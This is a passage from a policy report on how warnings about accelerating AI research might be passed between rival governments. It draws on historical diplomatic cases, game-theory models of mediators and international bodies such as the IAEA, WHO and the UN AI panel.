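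Unwritten messages caused trouble again in 1952, when Zhou passed proposals about prisoners of war through Panikkar. Beijing later sent a note that disappointed the Indians. Gifford, the American ambassador in London, reported that until then neither the Chinese nor the Indian embassy had put any of the proposals in writing. Bowles (1952) reported in *The Ambassador in India (Bowles) to the Department of State* that the Chinese foreign ministry had "reversed completely its position" when India's chargé d'affaires kept questioning it. Without a text, nobody could show whether China had changed its mind or Panikkar had misunderstood the offer.

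### Britain's warnings to Stalin

In 1941 Britain tried to warn the Soviet Union that Germany was about to attack it. The case is a good test of what happens when a third country stands to gain from being believed, because Britain had been fighting Germany with few allies since the fall of France and badly wanted the Soviet Union on its side. We can learn little about relaying from it, since Britain was not carrying anyone else's message.

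On April 3 Winston Churchill wrote to Stalin that, according to a trusted agent, Germany had begun moving armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland. The information came from decrypted German signals, which Churchill could not reveal. His ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, thought the message too fragmentary to do any good and delivered it only on April 19. On April 18, Cripps had given the Soviet government a memorandum hinting that Britain might be tempted to make peace with Germany if the war dragged on. He meant to make Moscow more cooperative, but he gave Stalin another reason to distrust whatever came from London.

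Stalin suspected that Britain wanted to provoke a war between him and Hitler. In mid-June, shortly before Germany invaded on June 22, the Soviet news agency publicly dismissed rumours of a German attack and linked them to Cripps.

Britain's interest only partly explains Stalin's disbelief. The United States, still neutral, had warned the Soviet ambassador in March. Stalin also rejected reports from his own spies in Berlin and Tokyo, who had no reason to serve Churchill. He was betting that Hitler would not attack until the war with Britain was over, and he feared that mobilising would give Hitler a pretext. A disinterested messenger would have given Stalin one less reason for suspicion, but he would still have been betting that Hitler would wait.

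### Iran's notice in April 2024

On April 13, 2024, Iran fired drones and missiles at Israel in retaliation for a suspected Israeli strike on its embassy compound in Syria. Iran claims it gave Turkey, Jordan, Iraq and the United States 72 hours' notice. Washington says it heard only through Switzerland, its protecting power in Tehran, after the attack had begun. Swissinfo's *Iran-Israel tensions* reports both claims and adds that the Swiss foreign ministry refused to comment.

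Both accounts could be partly true. Iran may have told its neighbours, expecting them to tell Washington, while American officials counted only what came from Iran through the official channel. Each government also had a motive to distort its account. Iran wanted to look restrained, and the White House would not have wanted to admit that Iran had given it three days' notice of an attack on an ally. American officials said publicly that they expected an attack, but they could have learned of it from intelligence rather than from an Iranian warning.

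The Swiss know when they received and delivered their message. Their silence protects the channel but leaves the dispute unresolved. Iran and the United States could have avoided this dispute by agreeing beforehand that only messages sent through the Swiss channel count as notice, and that the receiver confirms the time of each.

### What a different carrier could have cured

| Failure | Clearest example | Would a different carrier have cured it? |
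|---|---|---|
| Wording | Bajpai's missing sentence, 1951 | Possibly, but a written text is a simpler cure |
| Trust in the carrier | Panikkar, 1950 | Yes, if the new carrier had the same access |
| The carrier's interest | Britain, 1941 | Partly |
| Timing | Iran's notice, 2024 | Only if the carrier itself caused the delay |
| A decision already made | The advance into North Korea, 1950 | Probably not |

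An intermediary's stake in the outcome is harder to remove than mistrust of one diplomat. India could have replaced Panikkar with an ambassador Washington liked, but Nehru would still have wanted the Americans to halt. A country with no stake would avoid this problem, but it may also have little reason to risk carrying the message. Receivers can sometimes correct for a known bias, which game theorists have studied formally.

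Timing was a smaller problem in 1950 than Panikkar feared. He told Zhou that the Americans might cross the 38th parallel within twelve hours and that Delhi would need eighteen hours to receive his cable and act on it. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair. The Americans took six more days to cross, partly because they were short of food, fuel and ammunition. A faster intermediary would have saved a few hours, but Zhou could have gained a week by sending his explicit warning in late September, before MacArthur had his orders.

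A different carrier could help most with trust, but the obvious substitutes had much poorer access to Chinese leaders. In January 1951 Hutchison, the British envoy, had a long and fruitless discussion with China's deputy foreign minister, while Zhou himself received Panikkar, according to CIA (1951). In November 1950 Hutchison had told another vice minister that UN forces would respect the Chinese frontier. Holmes (1950) reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Holmes) to the Secretary of State* that when Hutchison suggested a demilitarised zone as his "personal view", the Chinese official asked whether he was speaking officially. China's major offensive began four days later. Panikkar claimed that even Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, had used him to send Zhou a reassurance on October 9.

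Panikkar's access and his bad reputation in Washington probably had the same cause, since Chinese leaders talked freely to him because he was sympathetic. A receiver in this position can use a well-connected envoy to obtain the message and a trusted one to ask the sender's foreign ministry whether the text is genuine. Hutchison had enough access in Beijing to ask that. Confirmation would have removed any suspicion that Panikkar had invented or embellished the warning, though Washington would still have had to judge whether Zhou was bluffing.

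## Can an intermediary make a warning more believable?

A receiver who knows which government sent a warning still has to decide whether the warning is true. A third party can help if it knows something the receiver doesn't and has no strong reason to lie about it. Game theorists have studied both conditions since the 1980s, mostly for wars and territorial disputes, and their results are less favorable to neutral intermediaries than many diplomats would expect.

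### Cheap talk between rivals

A warning without evidence is close to what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who has to act on it. If the two want different things, the sender can credibly report only a range that the fact falls in, not the exact fact. The further apart their interests are, the less the message can convey.

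In the standard textbook example, the level of danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants a response that matches it, the sender wants a response 0.1 higher, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants. If the sender reported "0.6", the receiver would suspect that the truth was 0.5. The sender would then inflate the figure further, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. The sender can credibly communicate only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If the sender wanted a response at least 0.25 higher than the receiver did, the receiver could learn nothing from any message.

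According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024), a sender and receiver can tell each other everything if they want exactly the same thing, but nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed. Washington and Beijing fall in between, because both would lose if AI escaped human control, but each would gain if only the other slowed down. A receiver therefore has reason to discount an alarming estimate even when the sender is honest.

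An acceleration warning puts the sender at a slight disadvantage by revealing something about its own pace. But a bluffing government reveals nothing true, so this disadvantage falls mainly on honest senders and does little to help the recipient tell real warnings from bluffs.

### From 20 per cent to 64

An invented example shows how much more believable an intermediary could make a warning. The receiver thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. It expects the sender to warn 90% of the time if the danger is real and 50% of the time if it isn't, perhaps to trick the receiver into slowing down.

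In 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 200, and the sender warns in 180 of them. In the other 800 there is no real danger, but the sender still warns in 400 of them. Of the 580 warnings, 180 are true, so a warning raises the receiver's belief that the danger is real from 20% to 31%. An intermediary that only carries messages would deliver all 580 warnings, so that belief would stay at 31%.

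Now suppose an independent checker examines each warning and endorses 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. It endorses 144 true warnings and 80 false ones, so belief in an endorsed warning rises to 64%.

The checker turns down 36 true warnings and 320 false ones, so a receiver who learns of a refusal should put the danger at about 10%, half its estimate before the warning. A sender with a weak case would avoid such a checker, so agreeing to face one is some evidence of honesty, provided that the sender can't hide the result.

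These figures assume the sender has no influence over what the checker sees. In practice, the sender owns the laboratory's data and may show only the alarming part, which makes false warnings harder to catch.

| What the intermediary does | True warnings passed | False warnings passed | Receiver's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries everything | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Checks independently | 80% | 20% | 64% |
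| Checks evidence that the sender partly selects | 80% | 50% | 42% |
| Checks evidence that the sender fully controls | 80% | 80% | 31% |

If an intermediary sees only what the sender wants it to see, its check makes the warning no more believable, however expert its staff. A check's value depends on how much more likely true warnings are to pass it than false ones, so a sender that wants to be believed should let the intermediary choose which records to open and which employees to question.

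The same arithmetic applies to a chain of intermediaries. If a second state repeats the first checker's endorsement without looking at the evidence, the receiver's belief in the warning stays at 64%. If the second state does its own check, equally accurate and with independent errors, belief rises to 88%. The receiver may be unable to tell whether the second state did its own check, and each extra state in the chain has its own reasons to slant the message.

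### When the intermediary knows only what it is told

The last row of the table resembles a general result in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010), which examines what a mediator adds if everything it knows comes from the two sides.

In the model, two countries are in a dispute that could lead to war. War would do the second country damage worth either 0.1 or 0.5 of the disputed prize, with equal probability, and only that country knows which. The first country can make a generous offer that the second will accept in either case, or a smaller one that it will accept only if the damage would be 0.5. The first country does better on average with the smaller offer, so it makes that one and runs a 50% risk of war.

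Honest information would prevent this war, but a country with high costs wants to appear to have low costs so that it gets the generous offer. It would therefore lie to its opponent and to any mediator the opponent believed. It has no reason to lie to a mediator the opponent ignores, but telling that mediator the truth wouldn't prevent the war.

Fey and Ramsay prove that a mediator cannot produce any outcome that the two sides couldn't reach by talking directly. The result holds for a mediator with any bias and for any number of meetings. It assumes that the secret concerns a country's own costs or resolve, that the mediator has no information of its own and can't offer rewards or make threats, and that either side can always choose war over a settlement.

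Their main exception is a mediator with its own source of facts. During a 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American official Robert Gates could draw on US intelligence and war games instead of asking either side how strong it was. He showed both governments the conclusions, which indicated that neither would gain from a war.

An acceleration warning contains two kinds of secret, the pace of research and the sender's intentions. A third party with access to a laboratory can investigate the pace of research, but intentions are much more like resolve, which is harder to check from outside. A third party can therefore add more credibility to the claim about research than to the statement of intentions.

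### Why a friend may be more credible than a neutral

An intermediary with good information may still lie about it. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) examined when a mediator has reason to be honest and found that neutrality can make a mediator less credible.

In Kydd's model, the mediator advises one side (the defender) on whether its opponent is likely to fight. The defender offers a bigger concession if the mediator describes the opponent as tough rather than weak, and this makes war less likely. A mediator that only wants peace will therefore call every opponent tough. The defender knows this, so it ignores the advice even when it is true.

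With Kydd's illustrative values, the temptation to lie is strong. Suppose the mediator's information, which is wrong 40% of the time, suggests that the opponent is weak. An honest report leaves a 20% risk of war, while a lie cuts the risk to about 3%. A mediator that dislikes war as much as the defender does will tell the truth only if it cares about the defender's share of the prize between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as the defender does. If it cares less, it exaggerates the threat to secure peace. If it cares more, it hides a real threat because it wants the defender to concede nothing, even when the defender would rather give way.

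So a mediator with poor information must be a rather close friend of the defender, but a better-informed one can be much less close. By the same formulas, a mediator that is wrong only 10% of the time needs at least about a sixth of the defender's own concern.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent General Vernon Walters to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri didn't believe it. Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to send the same message even if Britain had been bluffing. In 1999 Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, warned Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

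The second case is weaker than it looks because NATO had been bombing Serbia for more than two months, which gave Milošević other reasons to settle. Kydd also acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little.

A state known to want slower AI development everywhere would be like the peace-only mediator, because it would pass on almost any alarm. If it endorsed 95% of true warnings and 85% of false ones, its endorsement would raise the belief in the earlier example only from 31% to 33%. A state that depends on the receiver's AI industry would be more persuasive, because it would lose something if the receiver slowed down needlessly. But if it depended too heavily, it might suppress a true warning.

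A government's friends seldom know much about its rival. Kydd notes that the long contact that gives a mediator good information about a government also tends to make the mediator sympathetic to it. In 1950, India's ambassador in Beijing got the warning because he was close to the Chinese government, and Washington distrusted him for that closeness. A country friendly to China is unlikely to have its own experts inside an American laboratory, and an American company would resist letting them in.

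Vouching for the sender's intentions may call for a different intermediary. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd (2006) examined who can persuade two parties to trust each other enough to cooperate. In a single exchange, the mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate view on it and not stand to lose too much from conflict. This rules out mediators that are biased towards one side or care only about cooperation. The receiver's friend might therefore be best placed to vouch for the claim that AI research has sped up, while a state between the two camps might be best placed to vouch for the sender's promise not to exploit its lead.

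### Helping by keeping secrets

A mediator can also help by withholding information. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator with no bias and no information of its own. It questions each side in private, then proposes terms that either side may reject.

In an example with invented values, two countries are each equally likely to be strong or weak. War destroys a fifth of the prize they are fighting over, and a strong country fighting a weak one wins 80% of what is left. The equations give a 21% chance of war under the best available arrangement in which the two sides tell each other the truth directly. The best mediator reduces it to 14%.

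The mediator helps because it keeps what each country admits confidential. A weak country that admits its weakness directly to a strong one will have to accept a small share. With these values, the mediator instead proposes an equal split in about 31% of cases where one side is strong and the other weak. It also does so in some cases where both are strong. A strong country offered an equal split therefore can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak, and it does no worse by accepting than by fighting. Because a weak country loses less by admitting its weakness to the mediator than to its opponent, it has less reason to pretend to be strong.

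Some risk of war has to remain, or every country would claim to be strong. So the mediator must be prepared to walk away and let the conflict escalate when both sides say they are strong. Hörner and colleagues concede that a mediator who can't commit to this may achieve no more than direct talks would. Few governments would find it easy to abandon a negotiation to keep future parties honest.

This conclusion differs from Fey and Ramsay's because the two models involve different secrets. In Fey and Ramsay's model, each country hides how much war would harm it. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, each country hides how likely it is to win, which affects what both sides can expect from a fight. A lead in AI is more like the second secret, because the speed of one country's laboratories affects what its rival can expect from a race.

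A mediator could ask each government privately how fast its laboratories are moving and propose a limit on the pace without revealing who is ahead. This would help with the request in an acceleration warning but do little to make its claim more believable, since the receiver would learn less about the sender's laboratories than from a frank direct message. The mediator would also hold both countries' secrets.

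### Evidence from real disputes

The best estimates of how a mediator's information affects its success come from a 2008 study by the political scientist Burcu Savun, which Fey and Ramsay summarise. Savun used each mediator's diplomatic missions in the disputing countries, its trade with them and its alliances to estimate how much it knew, then modelled whether mediation took place and whether it succeeded. The predicted chance of success was 1.4% for mediators with no information, 6% for those with a little, 18% for those with a medium amount and 40% for those with a lot.

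Those differences probably overstate the value of information. A state with embassies, trade and alliances in a region can also offer rewards and make threats, and it may be closer to one side. Savun's measure can't fully separate what a mediator knows from what it can do. Her model accounts for informed states mediating far more often, but some may still have chosen the disputes that were easiest to settle.

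Fey and Ramsay ran their own test on records of 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984. Because earlier researchers had found that mediation helped, Fey and Ramsay separated plain go-betweens from arbitrators and from third parties that brought about negotiations. They then compared phases within each dispute, which left 1,008 observations. Plain go-betweens had no statistically significant effect on whether the dispute ended.

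That is weak evidence of no effect. The estimate is that a go-between multiplied the odds of an ending by about 1.5, but the margin of error runs from a 40% cut to more than a threefold rise. In the same table, third parties that merely helped the two sides talk to each other, for instance by providing a meeting place, almost tripled the odds, a statistically significant effect.

A laboratory experiment that Fey and Ramsay cite as support also fits their theory only partly. In a simulation based on a border crisis between Ecuador and Peru, 212 students at the University of Maryland negotiated with no mediator, with one who could relay messages and comment, or with one who could also change the payoffs. Only the mediator who could change the payoffs improved the average result and shortened the crisis. But pairs whose mediator could only relay messages and comment reached agreement more often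 than pairs with no mediator, which is hard to explain if such a mediator adds nothing. Real people may find it easier to compromise when a third person is involved.

Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, found a similar division in international crises from 1918 to 2001. Mediators who used rewards and pressure did most to produce formal agreements, while those who only facilitated communication did most to bring about a lasting reduction in tension. A government that sends an acceleration warning might care more about reducing tension, since its first aim is to avoid a panicked response.

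Research on civil wars somewhat supports choosing experienced envoys and using more than one. In *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue that diplomats who know the country and the combatants well are harder to mislead. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023) reports advantages for teams whose members lean towards opposite sides. It attributes them to each side worrying less that the other will break an agreement, which is a different problem from not believing a warning.

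These studies counted settlements. None measured whether a receiver believed a warning, and a government can believe a warning and still refuse to settle.

### How well does the theory fit an AI warning?

The models of Kydd and of Fey and Ramsay concern resolve, which nobody outside a government can measure. But a country that receives an AI acceleration warning has its own laboratories. If AI is speeding up research in the rival country, the receiver's engineers may see the same thing on a smaller scale, and their reports could matter more than any intermediary's. The models are therefore too pessimistic about whether such a warning can be believed, at least when the rivals are close in AI capability. A receiver that is far behind has less evidence to check the warning against.

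In Kydd's model, an alarming message makes peace more likely because the frightened side gives way. A government frightened about AI might instead speed up its own development. An intermediary that only wanted to prevent a race would therefore be tempted to play down alarming news, and a receiver who understood this would have good reason to take seriously any warning the intermediary did pass on. The effect of an intermediary's motives thus depends on how it expects the receiver to react, and two experts on the same government could easily disagree about how that government would react.

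A state that often carries messages also has a reason to be honest, because it loses future influence if the receiver catches it lying. The truth about the pace of AI tends to come out within a year or two, so a regular intermediary should be more careful than a model of a single exchange predicts. Repeated dealings help less with warnings about intentions, which can change after an honest report.

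The percentages are also simplified, because no government knows how often its rival would send a false alarm. Officials who deeply distrust a rival may put the figure near 90%, and they would then learn nothing from the warning itself. A pass from an independent checker with the pass rates used above would still raise their belief from 20% to 50%, so a good checker is most valuable where trust is lowest.

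### Whom did Britain's word persuade?

In December 2026 Britain publicly vouched for an American warning about secret AI discoveries. The US National Security Agency had warned on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but it gave no details. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The prime minister's office also said it agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

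Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the next generation of cryptography that Monday, and the NSA's notice did not make clear whether it referred to that work. Whitehouse did say that it referred to something else. An intermediary that has seen the evidence can answer a question like this without revealing it.

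Britain had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and there is no public account of how its agency checked it. If British cryptographers worked through the mathematics themselves, their confirmation was nearly as good as an independent check, because a method of attack either works or doesn't. If they relied on an American briefing, Britain was passing on the American claim and added little to its credibility.

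The agency also had an interest in being believed. It has been pressing British organisations to adopt quantum-resistant encryption, by the end of 2030 in the most important systems, and Whitehouse cited the discovery when he insisted that its deadlines "aren't optional". He may still be right, but a sceptic could compare his agency to the state that wants slower AI and welcomes any warning.

The confirmation was probably most persuasive to British companies and other American allies, who already trust the agency and mainly wanted to know whether the NSA's vague notice was serious. Beijing would have less reason to be persuaded. Britain shares intelligence closely with the United States, so the two could make the same mistake or pursue the same aim. In Kydd's terms, Britain is in Haig's position as a friend of the sender. Chinese officials may also remember that in September 2002 the British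 government published a dossier supporting American claims about Iraqi weapons, and that inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

Britain could make its claim more believable to Beijing by doing something that would be foolish if the claim were false, such as moving its own deadline forward at great expense. It has left the timetable unchanged, although the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Whitehouse's explanation was reasonable, since he saw no immediate threat and said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had the new protection. But the unchanged timetable wouldn't show a foreign analyst that Britain was alarmed.

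A claim about the pace of AI research would be harder to vouch for than a flaw in an encryption algorithm, because it rests on judgement. A Chinese cryptographer could test the attack directly if Britain shared the details, but Britain can't share them because they would also show China how to break the encryption.

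## Could an international body pass on the warning?

Governments that distrust each other often learn of a reactor leak or a new disease through an international body. Because such a body belongs to neither side, it would also avoid the suspicion Britain faces when it endorses an American claim. But no international body has a mandate to pass on AI acceleration warnings, and the nuclear and health systems work largely because other countries can detect radiation and disease themselves.

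### What states report after a nuclear accident

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The staff looked for a leak at their own plant. When they found none, Swedish scientists used the wind direction to trace the fallout to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident, but that evening Soviet television admitted in a few sentences that one had happened.

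Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear power, adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* at a special conference that September. The convention covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government concerned must immediately notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected.

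The first notice gives the nature of the accident, its time and its exact location. Later ones add the presumed cause, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective steps outside the site. Each country names a contact point that is available at all hours. The IAEA has to forward a notification at once to its members and the other parties, and it doesn't have to check the contents first.

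The convention doesn't require countries to report near misses or accidents whose effects stay inside their borders. It covers reactors "wherever located", including those on submarines, but it doesn't cover nuclear weapons. Countries may report weapons accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would. The country that had the accident decides whether the radioactive release could matter to any other country.

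An AI treaty that copied this wording would cover incident notifications but not acceleration warnings. The US–China incident channel has much the same gap.

### Rumours of disease

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a better model for news that depends on judgement. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), which bind nearly every country, require a government to report any event that may become an international health emergency, and to do so within 24 hours of assessing it. Four diseases are always notifiable, including smallpox and SARS. For most others, officials consider whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, they must notify WHO. A government that can't yet answer them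 may consult WHO in confidence.

Under a hypothetical version for AI, a government would consider whether AI does most of the research work at a leading laboratory, whether progress there has roughly doubled in a year, whether the laboratory expects a further jump within months, and whether a rival would take emergency measures if it knew. If the answer to at least two of these questions were yes, the government would have to send a notice. Officials could then act without first settling whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2.

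WHO also doesn't have to wait for the government concerned to report first. Training slides by WHO (2023) list media reports, informal information and reports from other countries among the sources it may use. It must then ask the government to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government turns down an offer of help and the danger justifies it, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

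The start of the Covid-19 pandemic tested these rules. On December 31, 2019, WHO's office in Beijing found a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website about a cluster of pneumonia cases. The same day, WHO's monitoring system picked up a report on ProMED, a mailing list for disease experts. WHO asked China for verification on January 1, and China replied on January 3, after the 24-hour limit. The reply described 44 cases of unknown cause, although at least one Chinese laboratory had already sequenced most of the virus's genome. Scientists published a full genome on January 11. WHO's first public timeline gave the impression that China had reported the cluster to WHO. WHO did not make clear until a revised version in June 2020 that its own staff had found the notice online.

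Informal sources worked very well, alerting WHO to the outbreak within hours of the first public notice. Verification worked much less well. WHO could make China respond but could not force it to answer fully, and it could not send inspectors without permission. The spread of the virus soon provided some of the missing evidence. On January 13 Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan, which Chinese officials could not have prevented by delaying their replies to WHO.

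WHO was slow as well. Its emergency committee split on January 22 and 23, and the director-general declared an emergency only on January 30. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August. Better notification rules would not have prevented that delay, because Guinea had already notified WHO.

### Giving secrets to an international body

A government can report an accident or an outbreak without giving away much of value, but the best evidence for an acceleration warning is secret and belongs to a company. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study when governments give such material to international organisations. They describe a "disclosure dilemma" in which publishing a secret would help to prove a claim but would also let others adapt in ways that hurt the country that published it.

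During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that showed Serbian leaders what outsiders could see. The leaders then had mass graves dug up and the remains scattered. The United States revealed similar information to the Soviet Union in October 1962, when it published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. A CIA memorandum from the following March, quoted in an early draft of Carnegie and Carson's theory chapter, said the Soviets now knew "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

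Company data create the same dilemma, except that commercial rivals, rather than intelligence targets, could exploit the disclosure. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give the European Union details of its shipbuilders' costs because competitors might use them. The Europeans couldn't tell whether South Korea was protecting a business secret or hiding a subsidy. A government that withheld its best evidence of AI acceleration would leave its rival with the same doubt.

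Governments often try to avoid the problem by publishing only the conclusion, without the sensitive details. Carnegie and Carson argue that this seldom works between rivals, because a claim without the details is a bare assertion by an interested party. An international organisation can help if it has what they call a confidentiality system, meaning rules on who may see a document, secure storage and penalties for leaking. It receives the secret, has its own experts compare it with other sources, and vouches for the claim by publishing a conclusion without the sensitive parts. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure of this kind.

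The theory's clearest example is the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. The United States had helped set up the tribunal but for years held back intelligence that linked senior leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal adopted stronger protections, American officials handed over more intelligence, which helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. The timing fits the theory, but the indictment came in May 1999, while NATO was bombing Milošević's country, which gave the United States a new reason to want him charged.

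The statistical evidence concerns the IAEA. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, combined new data on the intelligence that states gave the agency with an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency improved its protection of secrets, governments shared more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The second result is less convincing. According to their draft chapter, the end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms politically possible, and it could easily have reduced the number of secret nuclear programmes in other ways.

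Two episodes show how the agency adds credibility. In 1992 its inspectors took samples in North Korea, and their chemistry suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste from the separation. In February 1993 the agency's director, Hans Blix, showed them to the governing board in a closed meeting. The photographs and the agency's own samples supported each other.

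In the second episode, in early 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's experts found that the documents were forged, and its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on March 7. A body that has publicly rejected a false claim by its most powerful member is more believable when it accepts a true one. But the IAEA couldn't make the United States listen, and the invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later.

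Carnegie and Carson's theory only partly fits an AI acceleration warning. It explains why governments share secrets about other countries' violations, usually a rival's, and predicts that they will keep quiet about secrets that implicate themselves or their friends. An acceleration warning is mostly about the sender's own laboratories, so the usual motive for using a confidentiality system is missing. Admitting to fast AI research is less damaging than confessing to cheating, because no rule forbids such research. But the sender would still need a strong reason to tell, such as fear of what a frightened rival might do if it found out on its own.

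An acceleration warning also needs much stronger protection against leaks. Carnegie and Carson found that organisations seldom leak sensitive information, and the practitioners they interviewed broadly trusted the protections. One admitted, however, that member states expect a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. He considered the arrangement worthwhile because it kept out nearly everyone else. That is no use for an acceleration warning, because the rival whose laboratories would gain most from the data is probably among the few that can break in.

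A member state can also leak what it knows. In 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a document, apparently from Iran, with calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield, and the AP published it. Foreign Policy (2012) argued that too little was known about the document for it to support the claim that Iran was working on a bomb. The IAEA's members were already arguing about how the agency should investigate Iran, so the leak affected that dispute more than it improved anyone's knowledge of Iran.

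### U Thant's two appeals

The UN secretary-general can carry a message without any treaty on the subject, as U Thant did in October 1962. In *Unsung Mediator* (2009), Dorn and Pauk reconstruct what he did from White House recordings, Soviet sources and papers they found in the UN archives.

The Americans told Thant about the Soviet missiles in Cuba two days before President Kennedy told the public, and Thant kept the secret. His military adviser, General Indar Jit Rikhye, went to a secret briefing at the Pentagon and came back with an album of photographs.

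On October 24, a few hours after an American naval blockade of Cuba took effect, Thant publicly appealed to Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He proposed that for two to three weeks the Soviet Union stop sending arms to Cuba and the United States suspend the blockade. Neither side's diplomats liked it. The American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, asked Thant to wait a day because the appeal didn't mention the missiles, but Thant refused. The Soviet ambassador, who had no instructions from Moscow, scolded him for not condemning the blockade. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Kennedy it was "a very dangerous message".

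Kennedy changed his mind about Thant's usefulness that night. Khrushchev had just sent him a furious letter, some Soviet ships were still heading for the blockade line, and Kennedy wanted to let them stop without seeming to surrender. At about 11:15 p.m. he suggested that Thant ask Khrushchev to hold the ships back. Stevenson woke Thant to propose this. At 2 a.m. Secretary of State Dean Rusk cabled the exact points, and at 10:30 a.m. Stevenson gave Thant one typed page.

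Thant sent Khrushchev the message at 2:26 that afternoon, almost word for word, as his own proposal. He also sent Kennedy an appeal to avoid a confrontation at sea. Khrushchev's acceptance arrived the next morning. Kennedy's idea became a UN appeal in about 15 hours, quick for an office that people often call slow.

Thant was both a carrier and a mediator. He carried an American text under his own name, but he had also suggested in the Security Council on October 24 that the Soviet Union might withdraw its weapons if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. That trade became the core of the settlement.

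Dorn and Pauk set out to restore Thant's reputation and may give him slightly too much credit. American intelligence knew on October 24 that many Soviet ships had already turned round, before Khrushchev had answered either appeal. Thant gave Khrushchev a dignified reason for a retreat that was already largely under way. That still mattered for the remaining ships, because Kennedy told Macmillan he didn't want a fight at sea while Thant was trying to arrange a halt.

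Thant's request was also easier to accept than an AI acceleration warning. He asked for a short pause at sea, and each navy could see whether the other was complying. Khrushchev didn't need to believe any claim about American intentions beyond the next few days. Thant had less success when he had to help establish a fact. He flew to Havana at the end of October to arrange UN inspection of the missile withdrawal, but Fidel Castro refused to allow it on Cuban soil, so the Americans checked the withdrawal mainly by photographing missiles on the decks of departing ships.

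The arrangement of October 25 was also risky, because Khrushchev might have treated Thant as an American agent for the rest of the crisis if he had learned that Washington had drafted the appeal. A secretary-general who issued an American AI warning under his own name today would run the same risk with Beijing. He could reduce that risk by sending both governments the same questions about the pace of their research.

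### The AI bodies in late 2026

Five bodies or processes come closest to the task. None of them has the legal power to demand secrets from a government or company.

| Body | Members | Main task | Secret evidence | Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Yearly summary of the science | No special system | Experts from both; US voted against the appointments |
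| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Discussion among governments | None | Both may attend; US opposes UN governance of AI |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with some 30 countries backing it | Review of capabilities and risks | None; relies on published research | China backs it; US withheld support in 2026 |
| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the EU | Shared methods for testing AI | Some institutes see it, but the network has no right to it | US in, China out |
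| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding countries | Cooperation, standards and access to AI | No announced system | China in, US out |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 without a vote. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with 117 countries in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. Two Americans and two Chinese scientists nevertheless sit on the panel. The panel assesses existing research and may not prescribe policy, and both it and the dialogue cover only non-military AI. The assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, so a government with an urgent message could have to wait many months.

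The panel could still make a warning easier to believe by describing the signs of acceleration in advance. If scientists from both countries had agreed on those signs, an American message that listed them would sound less like a White House invention. But the panel couldn't confirm that the signs had appeared inside a particular company unless the company opened its records.

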